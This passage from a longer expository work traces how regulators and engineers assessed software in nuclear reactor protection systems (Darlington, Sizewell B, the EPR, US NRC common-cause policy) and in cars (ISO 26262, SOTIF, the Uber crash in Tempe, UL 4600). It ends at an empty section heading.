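Older systems did this with relays and analogue circuits. Engineers justified them by keeping them simple, duplicating channels, separating the channels physically and making faults tend to cause a trip. They could also calculate the effect of worn-out parts. Suppose that a channel fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average, and that technicians test it every 1,000 hours. Each failure then lasts about 500 hours before a test reveals it, so the probability that the channel is dead at any given moment is

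p = 500 / 100,000 = 0.005

If a trip needs two votes out of four, three dead channels will prevent it:

P(no trip) ≈ 4p³ = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but a mistake in design, calibration or maintenance can disable all four. Welbourne therefore thought no single design could justify a figure better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however many copies it had.

This limit applied to relays too, but software made it harder to show that a system was even that good. A British government study group warned in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that assessors must assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults.

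### Counting failures per demand

A broken protection system harms nobody if technicians repair it before the next demand, meaning the next fault that calls on it. The risk to the public is therefore roughly

releases per year ≈ demands per year × P(failure on demand)

Many regulators want releases of radioactive material from all causes to happen less than once in a million years. According to Welbourne, some faults, such as losing feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. Protection against those faults has to fail less than once in 10 million demands, because at ten demands a year that rate would produce one failure every million years.

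By the test-time formula, confirming a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand with 95% confidence would take 30 million failure-free demands, compared with 30,000 for 10⁻⁴. A single design can't reach 10⁻⁷ anyway, because all copies of it share the same mistakes, so frequent faults need two different kinds of protection.

France had already used this approach in its 1,300-megawatt reactors, which have a computerised protection system called SPIN. Welbourne understood the French claim to be about 10⁻⁴ for SPIN and 10⁻² for a separate system that covers the more frequent faults. The French treated the two as independent, although both use computers.

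### Darlington

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two independent shutdown systems that stop the reaction in different ways. In 1982 the utility Ontario Hydro decided to have software make the shutdown decisions in both systems at its new Darlington station, near Toronto. The programs had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired employee of the utility's successor. He dates the regulator's concerns to 1987.

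The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never assessed a computerised safety system. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the testing as surprisingly rigorous but the requirements documents as too vague. This vagueness also undermined the tests, because nobody could check the program's outputs against a complete statement of what they should be.

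The board asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. Under his scheme, the utility and the reactor's designer first wrote a mathematically precise description of each shutdown system in the form of tables. Suppose that a system must trip when the coolant pressure reaches an upper limit, and must not reset until the pressure has fallen to a lower one:

| Coolant pressure | Trip signal |
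|---|---|
| At or above the upper limit | On |
| Between the limits | Same as before |
| At or below the lower limit | Off |

A reader can easily see that the rows cover every pressure and do not overlap. A team of analysts then wrote a similar table for each subprogram from its code. Each table shows only how the outputs depend on the inputs, however many intermediate steps the code takes.

A second, independent team compared the two sets of tables. If the code switched the signal on only above the upper limit, not at it, the tables would differ in one case, and the analysts would have to work out whether that affected the system's behaviour. Finally, the regulator and the companies reviewed the results together, led by an independent consultant.

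Welbourne reports that the system also passed about 10,000 randomly generated trip tests. If the tests were representative, they show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure was below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. He understood the claimed probability for each system to be about 10⁻⁴, which is lower than the tests alone could establish.

The station was ready to start before this work was finished, and Wassyng and colleagues call the resulting delay "extremely costly". The board granted a provisional licence in 1990. It was satisfied that the software was safe, but it allowed no changes, because judging even a small one might mean repeating the whole inspection. Ontario Hydro had a fixed number of years to redesign the software to make it maintainable.

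For the redesign, engineers listed the changes they expected to need and confined each to its own part of the program. They specified some constants as ranges, so that later adjustments within those ranges would not need a new proof. They used mathematical tables from the start and checked the design against the requirements, then the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng report that a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified most of the functional requirements in the design.

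The regulator no longer had to inspect everything. It picked one part of the finished system and traced it from requirements to code, and the developers could not predict which part it would pick.

The utility and the designer turned the method into a standard, which they had revised by January 1995. The assurance lag for CANDU reactors was therefore about five years, counting from the 1990 licence. It is longer if counted until the method was proven to work at Darlington, where the work continued until 2002.

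### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, is Britain's only working pressurised water reactor. Its American designer, Westinghouse, gave it a computerised primary protection system with four identical channels, any two of which can shut down the reactor. The software had about 100,000 lines, five times as many as Darlington's. Most of it was general-purpose code for jobs such as communication and diagnostics, and relatively little dealt with the protection functions.

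The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the British regulator, had a "special case procedure" for equipment that nobody could justify in the traditional way. The utility, Nuclear Electric, had to assemble several separate lines of evidence. The NII wanted both excellent development and a thorough independent assessment of the finished product.

N. J. Ward's conference paper in *SAFECOMP '93* (Górski, 1993) describes the assessment. Ward worked for TA Consultancy Services, which sold the analysis tool MALPAS and used it to check the code against its specifications. The tool first checked for structural problems, such as loops that a program could enter at the wrong point. Next it worked out what each path through a procedure did to its inputs. In the last and most laborious step, analysts translated the English specification into mathematics, and MALPAS calculated the conditions under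 which the code would not meet it. If the analysts could show that these conditions were impossible, they had proved that the code met the specification.

The team grew from 15 people in early 1992 to more than 80 by May 1993. By April 1993 it had checked 55% of the final software and raised almost 2,000 comments, or about one for every 30 lines. Just over half needed no action, 40% led to changes in the specifications, and 8% led to changes in the code, none of them essential.

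A proof about the source code does not rule out mistakes in translating that code into machine instructions. Nuclear Electric's engineers therefore used MALPAS to show that the object code, the version stored in the system's memory chips, was equivalent to the source. Other teams manually reviewed the specifications and the design.

Static analysis also leaves out much of the software's timing and its interaction with hardware. For that, Rolls-Royce and Associates were to run about 55,000 randomly generated tests on one of the four channels. If the tests represented real demands and the system passed them all, the confidence that its failure probability was below 10⁻⁴ would be

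1 − e^(−0.0001 × 55,000) ≈ 99.6%

Ward expected the independent work to take about 250 person-years, as much as Westinghouse had spent developing and checking the software. That is one person-year for every 400 lines. The work was so laborious partly because Westinghouse had designed the software before the latest formal methods were practical, so the assessors had to apply mathematics to a program not written with proof in mind.

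### How the backup made a modest claim acceptable

Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that uses hard-wired logic and no computers. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

The software-based system had a required failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the NII's parent body, later gave the same figure for the claim in HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), a letter about a newer reactor. For the most frequent faults, the claim for both systems together was 10⁻⁷. If they fail independently, the hard-wired system must contribute

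10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³

Neither figure is extraordinary. The table shows what they imply for faults of different frequencies, chosen here as examples:

| How often the fault occurs | Failures to protect per year, software alone | With the hard-wired backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once a year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Once in 10,000 years | 10⁻⁸ | No backup needed |

Because of the backup, Nuclear Electric had to show only that the software's probability of failing on demand was no higher than 10⁻⁴, rather than the 10⁻⁷ required of software working alone, which would take 30 million tests to confirm.

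Two systems this different cannot share a programming mistake, though both could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the reactor. Daly and Orme's *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (1992) found that allowances for common-cause failure, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability anyone could claim for either system.

### The dispute over complexity

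In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the NII an open letter. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society considered it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also saw gaps in the demonstration that the software met its specification, and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. According to The Independent, the government's own nuclear safety advisers had similar worries about undetected faults and a weak backup.

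Roy White, Nuclear Electric's control manager at Sizewell, replied that the safety case did not need the software to work perfectly. The NII told the society that it was already dealing with every safety issue the letter raised. A minister reported this to Parliament in March, and Hansard (1993) also records that Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes.

White's answer was strongest for frequent faults, where the software could fail once in 10,000 demands and the backup would usually catch it. For rare faults that the backup did not cover, the reactor depended on the software alone. Those faults were acceptable because they were rare, but the estimate still relied on the 10⁻⁴ failure rate being correct. Upgrading the backup, as the society proposed, would have reduced that dependence.

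The NII was still assessing the software that October, and Sizewell B entered commercial operation in 1995. The same year, the government's advisers set up the study group that Littlewood chaired. Its members thought computers could make reactors safer, but they agreed with the critics about complexity and wanted designers to isolate the trip function from everything else. They also called the recent British experience very expensive, given the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator had accepted.

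### The EPR's control systems

The argument arose again over the EPR, a pressurised water reactor from the French company Areva. Areva and the utility EDF proposed two computerised systems for Britain and claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the main one and 10⁻⁴ for its backup. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower than the figure claimed for Sizewell B with its hard-wired backup.

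In its April 2009 letter, HSE called these figures very difficult, "if not impossible", to substantiate. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limited claims for a computerised system to 10⁻⁴, and as far as HSE knew, the backup had not been developed to the standards for reactor protection. The same company had originally developed both systems, and they were closely connected. Less critical systems could also send permissions and other signals to the main protection system, whereas British practice allowed communication only in the other direction.

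Areva and EDF could not simply lower their figures, because their own study showed that more credible ones would push the estimated risk close to or beyond HSE's limits. The 1998 study group had already rejected claims of extremely high reliability that assume two software systems fail independently.

On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They objected that the reactor's control systems, which run the plant normally, were too interconnected with its safety systems, which take over when something goes wrong. A safety system that protects against a control system's failure must not fail along with it. Areva and the utilities agreed to change the design, and the regulators accepted that each country might adopt a different solution.

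Finland's EPR, Olkiluoto 3, already had a hard-wired backup in its design, and Areva said Finland had validated the control architecture in spring 2010. In Britain, the companies made all network communication one-way, from the most critical systems to less critical ones. They also lowered their reliability claims and added a non-computerised safety system to compensate, as World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports. HSE then closed the main issue but kept some follow-up actions open.

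France's EPR was already at an advanced stage of construction. ASN later joined the British, Finnish, Swedish and Chinese regulators in *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), published by MDEP, a programme for sharing reactor reviews. The regulators reported that designers had modified parts of the original EPR design and that every EPR now had some type of backup, though the type differed between countries. They also warned against assuming that adding another system always makes a plant safer. In their experience, common-cause faults came mainly from incorrect maintenance and calibration, and an extra system adds to the maintenance and calibration a plant needs.

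Britain has kept much of the approach it developed for Sizewell B. HSE asked the EPR's designers for evidence of both excellent production and independent checking, as the NII had in the 1990s. The engineering company Atkins is using MALPAS again for the EPRs at Hinkley Point C. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes this as the tool's biggest formal proof. When ONR, the current British regulator, inspected the work in March 2024, engineers in Germany were still testing the first version of the protection software. A later version is meant for delivery to the site (ONR, 2024).

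## US nuclear policy on shared software failures

British regulators set a figure for how often a protection system's software might fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead required applicants to assume that the software fails in every channel at once, and to show what would then protect the public.

If a reactor's four redundant channels all run the same program, one mistake in it can disable all four at once. Analogue channels could also fail together, but the NRC explained in a 1994 guide that those failures could usually be attributed to slow processes such as corrosion or early wear. *Defense against common mode failures in protection system design*, a conference paper, adds that these failures were often spread out in time, which helped plants cope with them.

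A software fault can also disable more than one layer of defence. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021) lists four: the normal control systems, the system that shuts down the reactor, the system that starts emergency equipment, and the instruments that operators watch. An upgrade can merge the shutdown and emergency systems into one digital system, so a single software fault could disable both.

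### The 1993 policy

The NRC had been receiving applications for digital protection equipment since the 1970s. In July 1993 the commissioners who head the agency approved a policy for it, which the NRC reproduces in *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*. It has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the design's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and its diversity, and show that it has dealt with shared failures.
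2. For every event in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant must examine each possible shared failure and show that the design is diverse enough to cope.
3. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of doing the same job or another that compensates. There must be a documented reason to think that the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
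4. Operators must have displays and controls in the main control room, independent of the safety computers, so that they can start the critical safety functions by hand.

The commissioners softened the staff's proposal in two ways. They classed shared software failures as less likely than the events a plant must be designed for, so applicants could use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions. They also dropped the requirement that the manual controls meet the highest quality grade, and let reviewers decide case by case whether hard-wiring was practical. The American backup could therefore be a second computer system or an operator with enough time to act, whereas Sizewell B had hard-wired logic.

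### The 1997 study

The NRC held a workshop in September 1993 to agree on how to regulate digital systems, but it ended without a consensus. The agency then turned to the National Research Council, which appointed an expert committee. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) names eight issues that the industry and its regulator had to settle. Six are technical:

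- how digital equipment affects the plant as a whole
- software quality assurance
- shared software failures
- methods for assessing safety and reliability
- human factors
- the approval of commercial off-the-shelf products for nuclear use

The other two are the case-by-case licensing process and the adequacy of the NRC's own training, staffing and research.

The committee agreed that the NRC should keep assuming that shared software failures can happen. It disagreed with the agency about what counts as diverse. Under guidelines from 1996, reviewers could accept two systems that did the same job as long as they came from different vendors. The National Research Council cited the experiments in which separately written programs failed together, and added an example from commercial software. In 1990 a mathematician asked a program for the value of

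∫₀¹ √(x + 1/x − 2) dx

The right answer is 4/3. Four packages, written separately in different languages and countries, all gave −4/3, and only a fifth package got it right. A square root is never negative, so the integral can't be either. The expression under the root equals (x − 1)²/x, and anyone who takes its root as (x − 1)/√x gets the wrong sign, because x − 1 is negative between 0 and 1.

The committee thought that having the two systems perform different functions was more promising. It knew of no effective way to measure the diversity between two programs that do the same job and advised the NRC not to spend research money looking for one.

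The committee also found that the NRC had mostly devised a new review for each application because there were no agreed criteria. American plants had installed few large digital systems, so there was little experience to learn from. It suggested trying the draft guidance on foreign plants' systems and lending NRC staff to agencies that regulated similar technology.

### One upgrade under the review guidance

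NRC staff had meanwhile turned the 1993 policy into instructions for their own reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*. Applicants do not have to follow it, but they must explain where they depart from the NRC's criteria and why their alternative is acceptable. The latest revision is from 2024.

If a utility wants to replace the four analogue channels of its shutdown system with four identical digital ones, the reviewer first checks how much the system matters to safety. A shutdown system needs the full assessment, while a control room air cooler might need only a simple analysis.

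The utility can then try to rule out a shared failure. One way is to build diversity into the system, for instance by using two different designs. Each design must be able to do the whole job alone, and the two must not share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both.

Another way is testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination of inputs, in every possible sequence. Suppose that each channel reads four measurements and divides each into 4,096 levels. The number of combinations is

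4,096⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

At a million tests a second, this would take about nine years and would still not cover any sequences. Only very simple devices can pass this way. The utility may also propose its own method, such as a timer, independent of the software, that puts the equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding.

If none of this works, the utility assumes that all four channels have failed and goes through the plant's safety analysis event by event. For each event, it can point to something else that would protect the reactor, such as an existing separate shutdown system or an operator who would have time to act, if a human factors evaluation shows that the action is feasible and reliable. If neither is available, the utility can add a new diverse system. It can also argue that the consequences would be tolerable without any of these. For the more common events, that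 means radiation doses no higher than 10% of the guideline values and no breach of the reactor's coolant system.

The reviewer also considers what happens if the software acts when it should not. Starting half of the emergency cooling while reporting that all of it is running could be worse than doing nothing, because operators might take longer to notice. The manual controls must connect to the equipment beyond the software, so that the fault that disabled the channels cannot also block the operators.

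### The request to use risk calculations

By 2022 the industry wanted a way to avoid building the diverse system. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, made the case in a white paper, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022). It argued that the worries of the early 1990s, such as missing standards and lack of experience, no longer applied. Diverse systems were expensive to build and maintain, made plants more complicated, and gave no protection against a mistake in a shared requirement. In trials, teams using newer methods of hazard analysis had found design errors that the traditional approach had not dealt with effectively.

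In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a limited change to the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022). Applicants could use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor's core. If the assessment showed that a shared software failure added little risk, the plant could do without a diverse automatic system. But the staff would not accept a claim that good design had made the software less likely to fail, because there was too little experience to quantify the effect.

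The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), which reviews such proposals for the NRC, called the approach reasonable. It stressed the value of manual controls that do not depend on software, and worried that the new text left out the earlier discussion of hard-wiring. It asked the commissioners to confirm that any unchanged part of the 1993 policy would still apply.

The commissioners approved the change on 25 May 2023. According to the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), they also loosened the fourth point, so that an applicant could propose something other than independent manual controls if the plant was equally safe. The industry had asked for flexibility on this point and the staff had resisted. The memo that put the policy into effect, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), kept the unchanged parts of the 1993 policy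 in force, as the advisory committee wanted, including the direction that manual controls need not be hard-wired.

### How the calculation can replace a backup

The staff finished the new review guidance in May 2024, within the year the commissioners had allowed. In its simplest form the calculation is

added core damage per year ≈ demands per year × P(shared failure) × P(everything else fails)

The applicant normally sets the probability of a shared failure to 1. If the result is below 10⁻⁶ per year, and the added frequency of large early releases of radiation is below 10⁻⁷ per year, the reviewer can accept ordinary good design and checking. Above either limit, the applicant must provide a diverse system or justify other safeguards, with stronger evidence for higher risks.

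The table shows how reliable the rest of the plant must be to meet the core damage limit, for demand rates chosen here as examples. The last column uses the British figure of 10⁻⁴ for comparison.

| How often the function is needed | Highest allowed P(everything else fails), if the software always fails | The same, if the software fails once in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
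| Once in 10 years | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| Once in 10,000 years | 10⁻² | No limit |

A real assessment adds up all the events, including fires and earthquakes, and accounts for any operator action that the failure would hinder. Even so, the new option is most useful for rare accidents. If the plant needs a function every year, the other protection must be so good that the plant would probably need a diverse system anyway.

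The industry objected to setting the probability to 1. It said that risk models for fires were already pessimistic and that adding another pessimistic assumption could distort the results. It wanted to use justified best estimates in such cases. The NRC answered in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that existing data could not support best estimates. It does let reviewers accept a cautious value below 1 with enough technical justification. Both sides care about this number because lowering it to 10⁻⁴ makes the requirement on everything else 10,000 times easier to meet, as the last column of the table shows.

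### Oconee and Limerick

A product with general approval still requires separate work for each plant. Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina computerised its main reactor protection in the early 2010s, and is now adding a digital system called AFIS, which automatically cuts off feedwater. According to slides from the supplier, Mirion (2026), development of the equipment began in 2010. The NRC received a report on it in 2015 and approved the equipment for safety use in 2017. Engineers began supporting the Oconee project in 2024, and Duke ordered the hardware in early 2025, with the first shipment to an operating plant in 2026. The 2017 approval covered the modules and design principles, but left other matters for each plant to define.

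The modules have their logic built into programmable chips and run no software in service. The policy still applies to them because the NRC counts logic designed with software tools as software. The 1997 committee had also warned that putting a design on a chip does not make it easier to test.

The larger test was the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990. On 5 January 2026, the NRC (2026) announced that it had approved a plan to replace several analogue safety systems there with a single digital one. It said Limerick was the first operating American plant to receive permission for a major retrofit of this kind. Constellation (2026), which owns the plant, puts the project's cost at $167 million. Nuclear News reported that the Department of Energy agreed in 2021 to contribute $50 million.

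Limerick's upgrade includes a diverse system, although the plant was newly free to go without one. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, lists a separate Diverse Protection System, which runs on the plant's ordinary control computers.

### What the delay cost

Limerick's approval came more than 32 years after the 1993 policy. The assurance lag is harder to measure, because the NRC had a general policy long before it had a routine way to apply it. The lag was at least 17 years if counted from the first applications in the 1970s to 1997, when reviews were still largely customised.

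Keeping analogue equipment had drawbacks. In 1997 the National Research Council found that it had worked satisfactorily but was ageing, and that vendors were gradually ceasing to stock spare parts. Analogue electronics also drift out of calibration, which digital electronics mostly do not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that much of the American fleet still relies on analogue controls. Limerick's reactors have licences until 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News.

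The best figures on the benefits of going digital come from one utility, which the industry's white paper does not name. After the utility installed digital controls for feedwater and turbines, emergency shutdowns linked to those systems fell by 74% to 95%. This improved safety, because fewer shutdowns mean fewer demands on the protection system. But these were ordinary control systems, which the utility installed while the 1993 policy was in force, so the figures do not measure any benefits lost because of the policy. The white paper gives no failure rates for digital or analogue protection systems.

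Showing that caution prevented accidents is just as hard. Any shared failures it prevented would have left no record, and with so few digital protection systems in service, the absence of shared failures is weak evidence that these systems are safe. The policy also slowed the collection of data that might have justified relaxing it.

Faster approvals would not have solved this quickly. If 100 reactors all ran the same software and each needed it once a year, they would take 300 years to accumulate the 30,000 failure-free demands that support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Simulated demands, like the random tests planned for Sizewell B, could provide that evidence much sooner, but only if they resemble real ones. The NRC has said it will consider best estimates if future experience gives it confidence in them.

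## Car safety standards and machine-learning perception

Cars build up operating experience much faster than reactor protection systems, which may go years without being needed. Even so, the main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, doesn't require a measured failure rate for software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Like DO-178B, it requires stricter development where a failure would be more dangerous.

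### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

Engineers first list how a system could malfunction and in what driving situations. They then rate each combination on three scales, described in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the chance of being in that driving situation, runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (drivers can generally cope) to C3 (drivers mostly can't cope).

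A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the classes is zero, the table amounts to adding up the numbers:

| Sum of the three classes | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

Suppose power steering turns the wheels without a command. On a motorway this could kill people (S3), cars are often on motorways (E4), and the driver has almost no time to react (C3). The sum is 10, so the level is D. At parking speed the same malfunction might rate S1, E4 and C2, which gives level A. The steering has to meet level D because the car uses the same equipment in both situations.

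The level determines which methods the standard recommends. For handling software errors at level C, it highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system continues to provide reduced service after a fault. At level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a malfunction, so its designers will usually have to assume the worst controllability class.

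### Why learned perception does not fit

Perception software identifies objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Most of this software now relies on machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how using machine learning affects the standard's requirements.

The standard assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component should do and check each stage of the design against the stage before. But nobody can completely specify what counts as a pedestrian. Rules capture part of the concept, but people also rely on examples. Engineers can still write partial specifications, such as a rule that rejects any supposed pedestrian more than 9 feet tall.

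A set of training examples is a poor substitute for a specification, because a specification also covers cases that nobody has seen. The examples may not represent real traffic, and even a representative set contains few dangerous situations, since such situations are rare.

A car's perception network, like the trained networks proposed for aircraft, can produce wrong output even when its code has no errors, and reading the weights will not reveal why. Designers have to assume that the network will sometimes label a person as a car. Retraining it on slightly different data can also change the weights so much that an earlier assessment no longer applies.

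Of the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 apply to individual components. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of those 34 have no meaning for a trained model. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then calculated how much of the checking would survive. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then worked out

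share that survives = total weight of usable methods / total weight of all methods

| Situation | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Verification here includes reviewing and analyzing the design and code. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing would remain.

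Salay and colleagues suggested rewriting the standard to state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of trained models could find an equivalent. Rushby's criticism of DO-178B points to the same remedy. Salay and colleagues also wanted the standard to discourage end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because such a system has no stable parts to check separately. For the highest levels, they proposed redundant recognisers with different models and training data. That might help, but several models could miss the same unusual or badly lit pedestrian, just as several of the students' missile programs failed on the same difficult inputs.

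### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and one human operator, and it was travelling at about 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

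| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
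| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then held back the brakes for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over, but did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

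The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, which is about 45 mph, the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

That is about 1.4 seconds of travel, plus the time the brakes need to reach full force. The car first detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, so it had ample room to stop. By the time it identified the emergency, braking could have reduced the speed of the impact but not prevented it.

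The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and this crash does not easily fit that definition. The classifications were wrong, but most of the danger came from ordinary design decisions about tracking and braking, which reviewers could have questioned without examining the model's weights. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

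The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The vehicle was experimental, so the crash cannot show how well ISO 26262 works for finished products.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO wrote a separate standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It published a provisional version in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. The standard covers the limits of sensors and of algorithms, including trained ones, as well as misuse that designers could foresee, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

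Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that set off dangerous behaviour. Low sun might blind a camera, for example, or a person pushing a bicycle might confuse a classifier. The standard divides all driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios (area 2) by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. They then test whether the change worked. They use long road trials, randomised tests and simulation to find unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3). Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1, the known safe scenarios. The developer stops when it can argue that the remaining risk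 is acceptable.

How quickly testing reduces the unknown risk depends on how many different situations cause it. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles. If ten equally common situations account for all of these, a million miles of testing will produce each one about ten times, and engineers can fix nearly everything. If the danger comes from 10,000 different situations that each occur once in 100 million miles, the same testing will reveal about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 will lower the risk by only 1%.

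Simulation can cover more situations, but it may leave out the part of the system most likely to fail. *TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to look for unknown unsafe events in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 test runs, Autoware crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software was given perfect information about surrounding objects, so the tests could not have revealed a failure to recognise a pedestrian.

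Salay and Czarnecki also noted that the draft of SOTIF covered hazards and vehicle testing but had no equivalent of ISO 26262's detailed requirements for developing software.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case arguing that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but mainly to show that the developer followed the prescribed steps strictly enough. UL 4600 lists subjects that the argument must cover and leaves the choice of methods and tests largely to the developer.

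Independent assessors have to check the argument. The developer also has to track safety performance indicators after release, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If one claim is that the car almost never loses track of a pedestrian, the developer could count how often it does. Too many lapses would show that the claim was wrong even if nobody had been hurt. If someone had thought to track how often the Uber car changed its classification of an object, that indicator might have exposed the problem before the crash.

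*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, is ISO's first specification devoted to AI in cars. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs as well as by conventional errors, and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

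In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document it can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. By then Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had been carrying the public in driverless taxis for four years. ISO followed in 2025 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, on designing and testing automated driving systems as a whole. In February 2026 it marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

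### How many miles would be enough

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out in 2016 how far autonomous cars would have to drive to match that. By the test-time formula, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes

ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Passing would show only that the cars were no deadlier than the human average. To measure their death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

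The requirement is still much easier to test than aviation's. At 25 mph, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times aviation's limit of one per billion hours. A large fleet in public service can therefore collect evidence that could not be collected for an airliner, though it exposes the public to the risk while doing so.

### What driverless fleets have shown

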